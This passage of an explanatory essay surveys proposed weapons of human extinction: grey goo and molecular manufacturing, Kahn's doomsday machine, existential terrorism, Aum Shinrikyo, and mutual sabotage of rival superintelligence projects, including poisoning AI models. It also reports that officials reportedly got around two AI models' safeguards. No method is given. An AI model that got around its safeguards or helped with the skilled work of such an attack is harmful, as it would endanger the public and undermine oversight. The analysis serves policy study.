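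The paper's shortest warning time is for replicators that would float in the air, feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight, and block the light that crops need. Freitas calculated that instruments could detect a 1% dimming of the sun after 1.85 days and that the machines' combined shadow would cover the planet after 2.0 days, which leaves about three and a half hours of warning. He ignored the time the wind would take to spread the machines, so the figure holds only if they are released all over the world. More sensitive dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final density, which would give about 14 hours of warning. If nobody removed the machines from the air, crops would fail everywhere, including on the southern islands that might still grow enough food after a nuclear war.

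Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect all the scenarios he examined early enough to mount a defence. But his defences are as hypothetical as the threat. He proposed removing replicators from the air with a fleet of machines, unable to copy themselves, that would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. He also imagined 10²¹ monitoring machines that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, to guard against replicators that multiplied quietly and then attacked all at once. His more useful finding may be that a replicator able to eat all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort to design and would be very unlikely to arise by accident.

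### Factories that cannot live outdoors

By 2004 Drexler himself wanted people to worry less about grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. The machinery would sit in a fixed factory that depends on supplied chemicals and power, and could no more survive in a forest than a photocopier could. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics permits a runaway replicator. They thought governments should prohibit anything like one, and that deliberate misuse of ordinary molecular manufacturing was the larger danger. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had diverted attention from competition between states.

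GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (another name for the same technology) says competition might be dangerous because a state or group could develop new weapons more easily, then make them quickly and cheaply in large numbers with a very small industrial base. An article of the same title by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds that widespread access could let many people make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or catastrophic pandemics. That would be much like Bostrom's "easy nukes", which could bring down civilisation without killing everyone.

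Molecular manufacturing would at least weaken the argument that nobody could build the 16.4 billion drones needed to kill everyone. A factory that can build factories would become a million factories after only 20 doublings. If each then made 45 one-kilogram drones a day, together they would make 16.4 billion in a year. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, this would take about as much energy as all the electricity France uses in a year, which a large state could supply.

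But rival states might have their own factories and build defences just as fast. Cheap production makes a very large war easier to imagine, but the last few million survivors would be almost as hard to reach as before.

### Drexler and Smalley

All of this assumes that someone can build the machinery. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he called self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

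*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers that grip individual atoms. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position for ordinary chemical reactions, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) do without fingers.

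Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A machine that relied on them would share many of the limits of living things, he wrote, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would hold the molecules and keep them away from anything they should not react with. Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said that the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

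Neither man settled the question. Smalley showed that Drexler had not explained the chemistry in enough detail to convince a leading chemist, but he did not prove that the design could not work. Drexler had calculations but no machine, and he asked for an independent scientific review. Each also had a stake in the answer. Smalley feared that talk of danger would undermine public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler had spent years promoting molecular manufacturing. A commentator in The New Atlantis (2004) thought that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's version that held up. Even if that was right, the design could still fail when somebody tried to build it.

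Freitas and Merkle point out that Smalley's objections apply to building with positioned molecules, not to self-replication. Bacteria already replicate, and if Smalley was right that only water-based machines could work, a dangerous replicator would look much like an engineered microbe. Mirror bacteria, which Adamala and colleagues want nobody to create, are closer to grey goo than anything in Drexler's factories, and the scientific argument for taking them seriously is much more specific.

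### From 1986 to 2026

As of 2026, nobody is known to have built a molecular assembler. Scientists can move single atoms with a scanning probe microscope, as IBM researchers showed in 1989 when they spelled the company's initials in 35 xenon atoms. But at one atom a second, a single copy of Drexler's billion-atom machine would take nearly 32 years to build. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the technology as still at an early stage and largely confined to specialised fields. It also criticises the literature as often dominated by older, speculative papers that take too little account of recent advances or practical limits.

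Nobody can reliably predict when advanced nanotechnology will arrive, if it ever does. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when it might be developed. 80,000 Hours is confident that a simple form is possible but unsure about the advanced forms relevant to extinction.

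Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of extinction. Since then, people who work on these risks have mostly turned to AI and biology. Drexler himself published a long report on superintelligence in 2019. 80,000 Hours gives some of the reasons for this shift in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. It sees more concrete ways to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics, and it considers an existential threat from nuclear weapons or transformative AI more likely than one from nanotechnology. Researchers can also test an AI model or a pathogen, but they can only calculate what a replicator might do. These are sensible reasons for deciding what to work on now, but they don't make a replicator any less dangerous if someone builds one.

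### Military nanotechnology today

In *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, the physicist Andre Gsponer (2002) argued that the nearest danger was the refinement of nuclear weapons. He thought the worry about distant replicators overlooked what weapons laboratories were already doing. He traced nanotechnology partly to nuclear laboratories, which wanted tiny, rugged parts for the mechanisms that arm warheads and keep them safe. Better materials and smaller parts could make warheads easier to use and suit them to new missions, such as attacking buried bunkers.

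He also feared a new generation of small fusion weapons with little or no radioactive fallout. Their explosive power would be equivalent to anywhere from less than a ton to many tens of tons of conventional explosive. Because they would be much weaker than existing nuclear weapons, leaders might use them without feeling they had broken the taboo against weapons of mass destruction.

Gsponer used "nanotechnology" very broadly. One of his examples, a set of gears 50 micrometres across, is 500 times larger than the usual upper limit for the field. He expected controlled fusion explosions in the laboratory within 10 to 15 years, but 20 years passed before the US National Ignition Facility got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered. Those lasers fill a building the size of three football fields, so turning the laboratory experiment into a weapon would still be a very large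 step.

Even if he was right about the weapons, each would be hundreds of times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb. They could contribute to a global catastrophe only by starting a war that escalated to the large warheads states already have. The largest of the simulated nuclear wars left about a billion survivors. Other military uses of nanotechnology, such as tougher materials and sensors that detect chemical weapons, are even less of a threat to the species.

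### Proposals for treaties and bans

In 2002 Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, warned that nanotechnology could lead to enhanced or new weapons of mass destruction. According to Gsponer, he wanted people to consider urgently whether states could negotiate an "inner space treaty" to guard against them. The name recalls the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit but lets them launch satellites.

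Gsponer supported the idea and suggested that the treaty ban the military development and use of nanotechnological devices and techniques. Taken literally, this would stop an army from using modern computer chips or the sensors that warn soldiers of nerve gas. His argument for acting early was stronger. He wrote that for over thirty years arms controllers had assumed nobody would build missile defences because they would never work well enough, and then found governments trying to build them anyway. He therefore wanted any treaty to cover all reasonable long-term applications, even doubtful ones.

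The physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud argued for preventive arms control, which means limiting military uses of a technology before anyone deploys them. It targets particular applications, such as very small armed robots, so civilian research can continue. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign organisation ETC Group instead wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnological research until safety questions had been settled. The group was largely concerned about the untested effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, so its proposal treated nanotechnology as a safety problem rather than a weapon.

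Freitas and Merkle opposed blocking molecular nanotechnology as a whole, arguing that a block would fail and would mainly delay the responsible groups who might develop defences. Freitas proposed a much narrower restriction, an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and replicate by themselves. Computer simulations of them would continue.

This is close to Kurzweil's objection to Joy, and it is weaker for nanotechnology than for biology, where a person with a modest laboratory can already do a good deal with microbes. Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would require a coordinated engineering effort in several stages and could not emerge from scattered science projects. If so, a small hidden group is unlikely to develop it first, and governments would have a few large programmes to watch. That would change once finished factories could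 make more factories for anyone who had the instructions.

A mechanical replicator would probably fall outside both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions, since it would be neither an organism nor a toxic chemical. If someone built it as a weapon, the open clause of the 1948 definition could cover it, but that definition does not itself prohibit anything.

### The four questions for nanotechnology

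| | Could it kill everyone? | Does anyone make or use it to harm? | Does someone direct it? | Can an outsider tell it from peaceful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living replicator | Possibly, if anyone could build one and nobody could stop it; neither is known | No known case | Only until its release | Fairly easily once complete, but early research could look innocent |
| Weapons made by molecular manufacturing | Very unlikely through numbers alone; otherwise it depends on the weapon | Nobody can make them yet, but states would have reasons to | Usually | Often for the weapon, but not for the factory |
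| Present military nanotechnology | No | Yes | Yes | Often not, because many materials and sensors also have civilian uses |

If Phoenix and Drexler are right that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, governments could ban such replicators with very little loss to industry. The ban could apply regardless of the makers' intent, as could a ban on mirror bacteria. A molecular factory would be harder to regulate because the same factory might make both solar panels and munitions. An inspector would have to know what it was making and for whom.

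## Who would use a weapon that kills its user

People use weapons to get something, such as territory, revenge or protection. A weapon that killed everyone would kill its user and everybody on the user's side, so it would help almost nobody get what they want. The term "weapon of human extinction" can therefore look like a contradiction.

People could still have reasons to hold such a weapon. A government can gain from a threat that it would never want to carry out. An attacker can misjudge a weapon, for example by wrongly believing that it could control mirror bacteria. A very small number of people may want everyone dead. States may also race to build a dangerous technology because they fear falling behind, and accept a risk of extinction that they neither want nor threaten.

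### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described the purest example of such a weapon in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that for $10 billion (roughly $110 billion today), the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would put it out of an enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

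The owners would build the machine to convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that an attack would kill him and his whole population, and they would hope it never went off. He might doubt an ordinary threat of revenge, because a president whose cities had already been destroyed would gain little by destroying others. The computer would remove that doubt because the president would have no part in the decision to retaliate.

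Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). The doomsday machine does very well on the first three, but Kahn rejected it as not controllable enough. If deterrence fails, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He did not think giving the decision back to people would solve this, because no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

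A government might still want a doomsday machine because it could appear to save lives. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 85% of humanity. The machine halves the chance of war, but any war now kills everyone. The expected share of humanity killed each year falls from 0.85% to 0.5%, but the annual chance of extinction rises from almost nothing to 0.5%, or about 39% over a century.

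The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make the machine worse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the report was false. Kahn's sensors would have detected explosions, not launches, so this error would not have set off his machine. But any error that did set it off would have killed everyone, because no officer could have overruled the computer.

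Kahn also imagined a version of the doomsday machine that would punish much smaller offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected the Soviet Union committing one. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine, so the two machines could not safely coexist.

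Kahn found that almost everyone he spoke to thought the idea of a weapon that kills its user unacceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union were both satisfied enough with the world to want to preserve it. He was less sure about future powers, which might be rich and technically competent yet "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". A regime that expected to fall anyway would have much less to lose. If biotechnology ever made such a threat cheap, even a weak state could afford it.

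The closest anyone has come to building Kahn's device is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was meant to launch the country's missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts it left the last decision to officers in a bunker. It would have fired an ordinary nuclear arsenal, which would probably have left survivors. Kahn's device remains imaginary, but it shows that a weapon of human extinction is not a contradiction, because a government could build one for a rational purpose and keep it for decades without ever wanting to use it.

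### The security dilemma

A state can also put itself in danger while trying only to defend itself. The political scientist John Herz described this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1950. If a country buys missiles to protect its border, its neighbour can't be sure they are for defence and buys some too. The first country then feels less safe and buys more. The dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look like offensive ones and when a small lead could decide a war.

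In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, McIntosh (2010) applied this idea to technologies that change human beings, such as genetic modification and brain implants. He expected states, companies and even powerful individuals to adopt them for fear that their rivals would. His example was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which had tried to keep soldiers mentally fit for at least 96 hours without sleep. An army facing such soldiers would want the same treatment for its own.

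McIntosh saw few logical places to stop. Armies might next weaken soldiers' natural reluctance to kill, and if the change were inheritable, their children would be born without it. He called this speculation. He argued more generally that even people who would prefer a gentler humanity could not safely become gentle alone, because those who did not would have an advantage over them.

He went too far in calling it "virtually certain" that regulation would fail. He himself noted that the superpowers had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and developed routines to control their own. Later events also count against his prediction. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and no government is known to have responded with a breeding programme of its own. This is only weak evidence, though,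 because the edit was meant to make the girls resistant to HIV, which has little military use. A treatment that made soldiers much more effective would be a harder test of regulation.

McIntosh listed human extinction among the possible consequences. But people could change themselves gradually, without the changes killing anyone, until none of their descendants counted as *Homo sapiens*. This would not be extinction in the sense of every human being dying. His argument is more worrying when the technology that rivals feel obliged to adopt could itself kill people, as some people fear AI could.

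### Terrorists who might want to end humanity

Deterrence and arms races both assume that the people involved want to live. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider people who might not. They define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group, or even an individual, that might cause existential harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Existential harm here means human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, so the term also covers disasters that many people would survive. Terrorism usually involves sending a message, but their definition does not require one because extinction would leave nobody to receive it.

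Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group, and the members of a group usually need to share the motive. If one person in ten million wanted everyone dead and one in ten thousand could help to build a suitable pathogen, 820 people would have the motive and 820,000 would have the skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is only 0.08, and a team of five such people would almost never form by chance. A leader who could convert skilled people to the cause would overcome this shortage, as would an AI system that could do the skilled work.

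Kallenborn and Ackerman looked for beliefs that could unite a group and found three plausible ones. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, though most of them are content to wait for it to end. Extreme environmentalists may want humanity, or at least civilisation, gone so that other species can flourish. The third belief, strong negative utilitarianism, is the philosophical view that reducing suffering matters above everything else, so ending all human life could seem kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no group that had explicitly adopted this view.

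They credit the philosopher Émile Torres with drawing their attention to it. Torres's own typology of people who might want to end humanity also includes apocalyptic believers, ecological extremists and people who conclude from a moral theory that the killing is justified. The remaining category is idiosyncratic people with private reasons, such as a mass shooter who would kill everyone in the world if he could. Torres argued that a dangerous tool leads to catastrophe only in the hands of a suitable agent, and that researchers had studied the tools far more than the agents.

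Many of the people in Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples did not want everyone to die. RISE, a small American group of the early 1970s, planned to repopulate the Earth with enlightened revolutionaries. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", would have been satisfied with the end of civilisation. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself if it meant millions would die, which falls short of extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a "cancer", is a clearer case of wanting extinction. But the manifesto's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", is also the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the manifesto.

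### What such a group would have to do

Kallenborn and Ackerman considered several ways in which terrorists could threaten humanity's survival.

| Route | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Releasing an engineered pathogen | Extremely high technical skill |
| Indirect attack | Tricking nuclear states into a war | Leaders have to react as the attackers expect |
| Spoiling a rescue | Sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid | The other danger has to be imminent |
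| Unintended harm | Provoking a government into a reckless response | A long chain of other people's decisions |

Kallenborn and Ackerman thought biological weapons were the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly use in a direct attack by themselves, because organisms reproduce. New techniques have lowered the skill required. In 2017, for example, a small company synthesised horsepox, a virus harmless to humans but related to smallpox. Experts disagree about how much this helps a terrorist, since scientists still understand little about how genes work together. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from superintelligence and self-replicating nanomachines at zero because neither exists. If somebody invents them, safety standards will offer little protection against terrorists, who can ignore those standards.

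Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to exploit states' arsenals. They might break into a command system, feed false data to an early-warning system, or attack one nuclear power and plant evidence against another. The last of these would probably work only during a crisis, and even then the attackers could not be sure how leaders would respond. Even if they started a nuclear war, some people would probably survive it.

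Sabotaging a rescue would take much less skill. Someone inside a space agency could in principle doom humanity by delaying a mission to deflect an asteroid. But large asteroids rarely come close, and governments could try again with most other dangers. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, leaders could meet again a few weeks later. Kallenborn and Ackerman also use "planet-killer" rather loosely, since they describe an asteroid one to two kilometres across as killing a substantial fraction of humanity, not all of it. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across and had over a hundred times the mass.

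Terrorists with ordinary aims might also increase the danger by accident. After an attack with a man-made virus, governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists could not respond to a later pandemic. Or a government might hurriedly remove the safeguards from a superintelligence so that the system could hunt down the attackers.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it is theoretically possible. A direct attack would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, even one backed by a state. The easier routes depend on rare circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman call their assessment preliminary and warn that technology may lower the barriers. Their reasoning is sound, but it rests on judgements about each route because nobody has data on successful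 cases.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the failed anthrax attacks of 1993, is the best-known case of a group with both apocalyptic aims and substantial resources. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum turned to violence after failing to win election to parliament in 1990. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

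Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, including trained chemists and biologists. The cult built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. Few terrorist groups have had as much money or as many scientists.

The cult's attacks fell far short of its aims. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and was harmless to people. On 20 March 1995 members released impure sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The police then raided the cult's buildings and arrested its leaders, and Japan executed Asahara in 2018.

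Aum's failure suggests that money, scientists and a wish for the apocalypse are not enough. But Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be a poor guide, because a successful attempt might not resemble them. Aum also never attacked with a contagious agent, so its record is weaker evidence about a group that used one.

Asahara wanted a world war that he and his followers would survive. A law against weapons made to cause human extinction would therefore not have applied to him if prosecutors had to prove that he wanted everyone dead. Prosecutors did not need such a law, because spreading nerve gas on a train is murder under any country's criminal code.

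### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

The organisations best able to build superintelligence are large companies and powerful states, whose leaders presumably want to live. They might still build it because of the security dilemma. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that if it holds back, there is a 50% chance that its rival will build it anyway, with the same risk. Holding back alone would only reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, and half the time it would leave the rival in charge of the world. If each could be sure that the other would stop, the risk would fall to zero.

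Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way to stop both sides that doesn't require them to trust each other first. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state whose rival was close to superintelligence would face a threat to its survival whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. It would sabotage the project before it was finished, and because every state could foresee this, none would openly bid for dominance. They expect this to arise by default, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

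The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and end, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds poisoning AI models and destroying chip supply chains, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* mentions strikes on the energy supply. This threat is much milder than Kahn's because it targets a project rather than a population. MAIM is also meant to keep the dangerous machine from being built, whereas a doomsday machine has to exist to deter an enemy.

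In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the scheme. Mazarr has since restated and added to their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security.

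Deterrence by sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI facilities, but Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

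Sabotage also requires knowing what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja place it at the point when AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and begin to design their successors. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold, since American generals have left it unclear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But an uncertain threshold is less dangerous when everyone can see the attack. Under MAIM, a state might have to guess both what the threshold was and whether its rival had crossed it.

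Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would make anyone stop. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else. This is a fair point about delay, but it implies that sabotage alone may not deter a determined rival.

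The most serious worry is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because each side could strike back, so neither had reason to strike first. MAIM instead depends on striking first, and he and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wohlstetter reports that Kahn had given a similar warning about nuclear forces that looked trigger-happy, because each side might attack out of fear that the other was about to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence would produce these fears anyway, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are probably right that the fears would exist without MAIM, but rivals have not yet accepted inspections, and a doctrine of early attack would be risky until they did.

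Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence would suddenly put one state in charge. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, none of which would justify an attack. He prefers mutual promises not to attack, backed by better intelligence and defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. These proposals might reduce the danger of war, but they would do less to stop a state from building an AI that nobody could control.

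### Motive and the weapon label

The evidence about motive counts against calling whole technologies weapons of extinction. Almost nobody who works on AI, nanotechnology or genetics wants to hurt anyone, and even most of the violent people in Kallenborn and Ackerman's account expected someone to survive. No state is known to have tried to make a weapon that would kill everyone, and Kahn's argument explains why states with much to lose would not want one.

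Even a rare motive is dangerous if, as Joy feared, very many people come to have the means to act on it. An attacker could also cause human extinction without intending to. Someone who released a contagious disease to kill the people of one country might kill everyone else as well. The disease would still be a weapon because he had used it as one, so the label "weapon of human extinction" fits such a pathogen whatever its maker expected it to do.

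The label is much less useful for a race between states. An intelligence agency looking for people who want to destroy humanity might find someone like Asahara, but it would miss the officials and engineers who build a dangerous AI because they fear someone else will build it first.

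## What the label would change

People who want a technology classed as a weapon of extinction hope governments will act sooner and more firmly than they would against an ordinary hazard. Governments have already applied similar labels to weapons nobody had built, to gene editing and to a drug. In June 2026 the United States treated two AI models as controlled exports. These cases give some idea of what another label would achieve.

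### Fifty years of votes on new weapons

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", as quoted by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Commission of 1948 defined this class of weapons. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban new weapons of this kind before anyone had built them, and its diplomats later gave examples such as particle beams and infrasound. The United States and its allies doubted that anyone could verify a ban on unspecified weapons, and preferred to negotiate about particular weapons once someone could describe them.

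States never agreed on the general treaty, and the Western approach had mixed results. A convention against altering the environment as a method of war opened for signature in 1977. The United States had tried this in Vietnam by seeding clouds over enemy supply routes. Two years later the superpowers jointly proposed banning radiological weapons, but the talks failed, even though the weapon was well defined and nobody was known to have it.

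Belarus reintroduces the Soviet idea every three years as a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 4 December 2023 by 180 votes to 3, with 1 abstention. The Assembly asks the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, to keep new types of WMD under review and, when necessary, to recommend talks on "identified types". The Conference has never made such a recommendation. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision, and it has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. American diplomats have objected that the new weapons are hypothetical and that discussing them distracts from existing ones.

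The item came up again in autumn 2026, and the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted it in early November with 177 states in favour, according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. The slightly lower number does not mean that support has fallen, because committee and full Assembly counts often differ by a few votes. The number of co-sponsors has dropped more, from the 35 that BelaPAN, another Belarusian agency, reported in 2020 to 20. That may have more to do with Belarus's support for Russia's war in Ukraine than with views on future weapons.

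A government gives up nothing by voting for the initiative, since the text names no weapon, though the Belarusian foreign ministry took the 177 votes as proof that it is in demand. To use the procedure against a technology, a state would have to identify a type of weapon and then persuade all 65 members of the Conference, including any that wanted to build it. A free-living molecular replicator might be suitable, because nobody has one and other treaties probably don't cover it. "AI" would not be suitable, because it is a field and not a type of weapon.

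### Gene editing and fentanyl

In February 2016 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, included gene editing in the WMD chapter of his annual threat report to Congress, alongside matters such as North Korea's nuclear programme and chemical weapons in Syria. He argued that research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from Western ones probably increased the risk that someone would create harmful biological agents. He did not claim that anyone had made a weapon this way, or that gene editing could cause human extinction.

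Clapper's report had no legal force. Congress had already set the strictest American limit on editing human embryos in December 2015, when it stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that involved inheritable changes. Its reasons were ethical and medical, and unrelated to weapons. Some funding followed the report in 2017, when DARPA awarded $65 million to seven teams looking for ways to control, block or reverse gene editing. The timing suggests a shared concern, but DARPA might well have paid for this research anyway. The label did little harm to the field, mainly because it changed so little. Medical research continued, and in December 2023 the FDA approved the first treatment made with CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease.

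On 15 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its main ingredients as weapons of mass destruction. He told prosecutors to seek heavier sentences and the Treasury to go after traffickers' assets and banks. He also told the Pentagon and the Justice Department to consider whether the military should help under a law written for emergencies involving such weapons. This last instruction was the most distinctive because it could bring soldiers into what is normally police work.

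The order could not change criminal law, which is up to Congress, or create a budget. Federal law already allowed a life sentence for selling fentanyl that killed someone. Five months earlier, without mentioning WMD, Congress had permanently placed chemicals related to fentanyl under the strictest drug controls and made it easier for scientists to get permission to study them. American forces had also been attacking boats suspected of carrying drugs since September, before the order applied the label that some feared would lead to military action.

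It is too early to say whether the order has saved lives. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to about 48,000 in 2024, the year before Trump signed it, so any later fall may continue an existing trend.

Fentanyl also shows how misleading a label based on lethality can be. Two milligrams can kill, so 16.4 tonnes would contain a lethal dose for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. A lorry carrying that much would not threaten the species, because someone would have to get the drug into every person. Fentanyl can be a weapon on a smaller scale. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing related drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 of them died. The chemical weapons treaty already forbids using such drugs to attack people, but it does not treat a street dealer as the owner of a chemical weapon.

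### Two AI models under export control

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and far fewer users. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic received a US government order at 5.21 p.m. that Friday to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. In practice this was a licence requirement. Any foreign person would have needed Commerce Department approval to use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

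Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The concern was cybersecurity, particularly the search for software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding, but it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

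National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. According to the article, the duty to comply extended well beyond chatbot use. A firm whose sales software automatically sent requests to Fable 5 might have broken the rules if a foreign employee or contractor used that software, so companies had to check their own systems for the model.

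Officials took a leading AI product away from its users three days after its release, without having to call it a WMD or show that it could kill anyone. This is strong evidence that governments can act quickly on AI without a new category of weapon. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If the company had published them for anyone to download, the order would have achieved very little.

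But the order was poorly matched to the danger. Officials used export law because it was already in place, and export law sorts people by country. If anyone can bypass a safeguard, an American criminal can do it just as a foreign one can, while a hospital in Lyon that wants to repair its own software poses no threat.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). He told the company that officials had assessed the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that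 neither side explained what had changed technically. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models became safer, or what test the next model has to pass. Gupta and Reddie had made a similar complaint about the chip rules.

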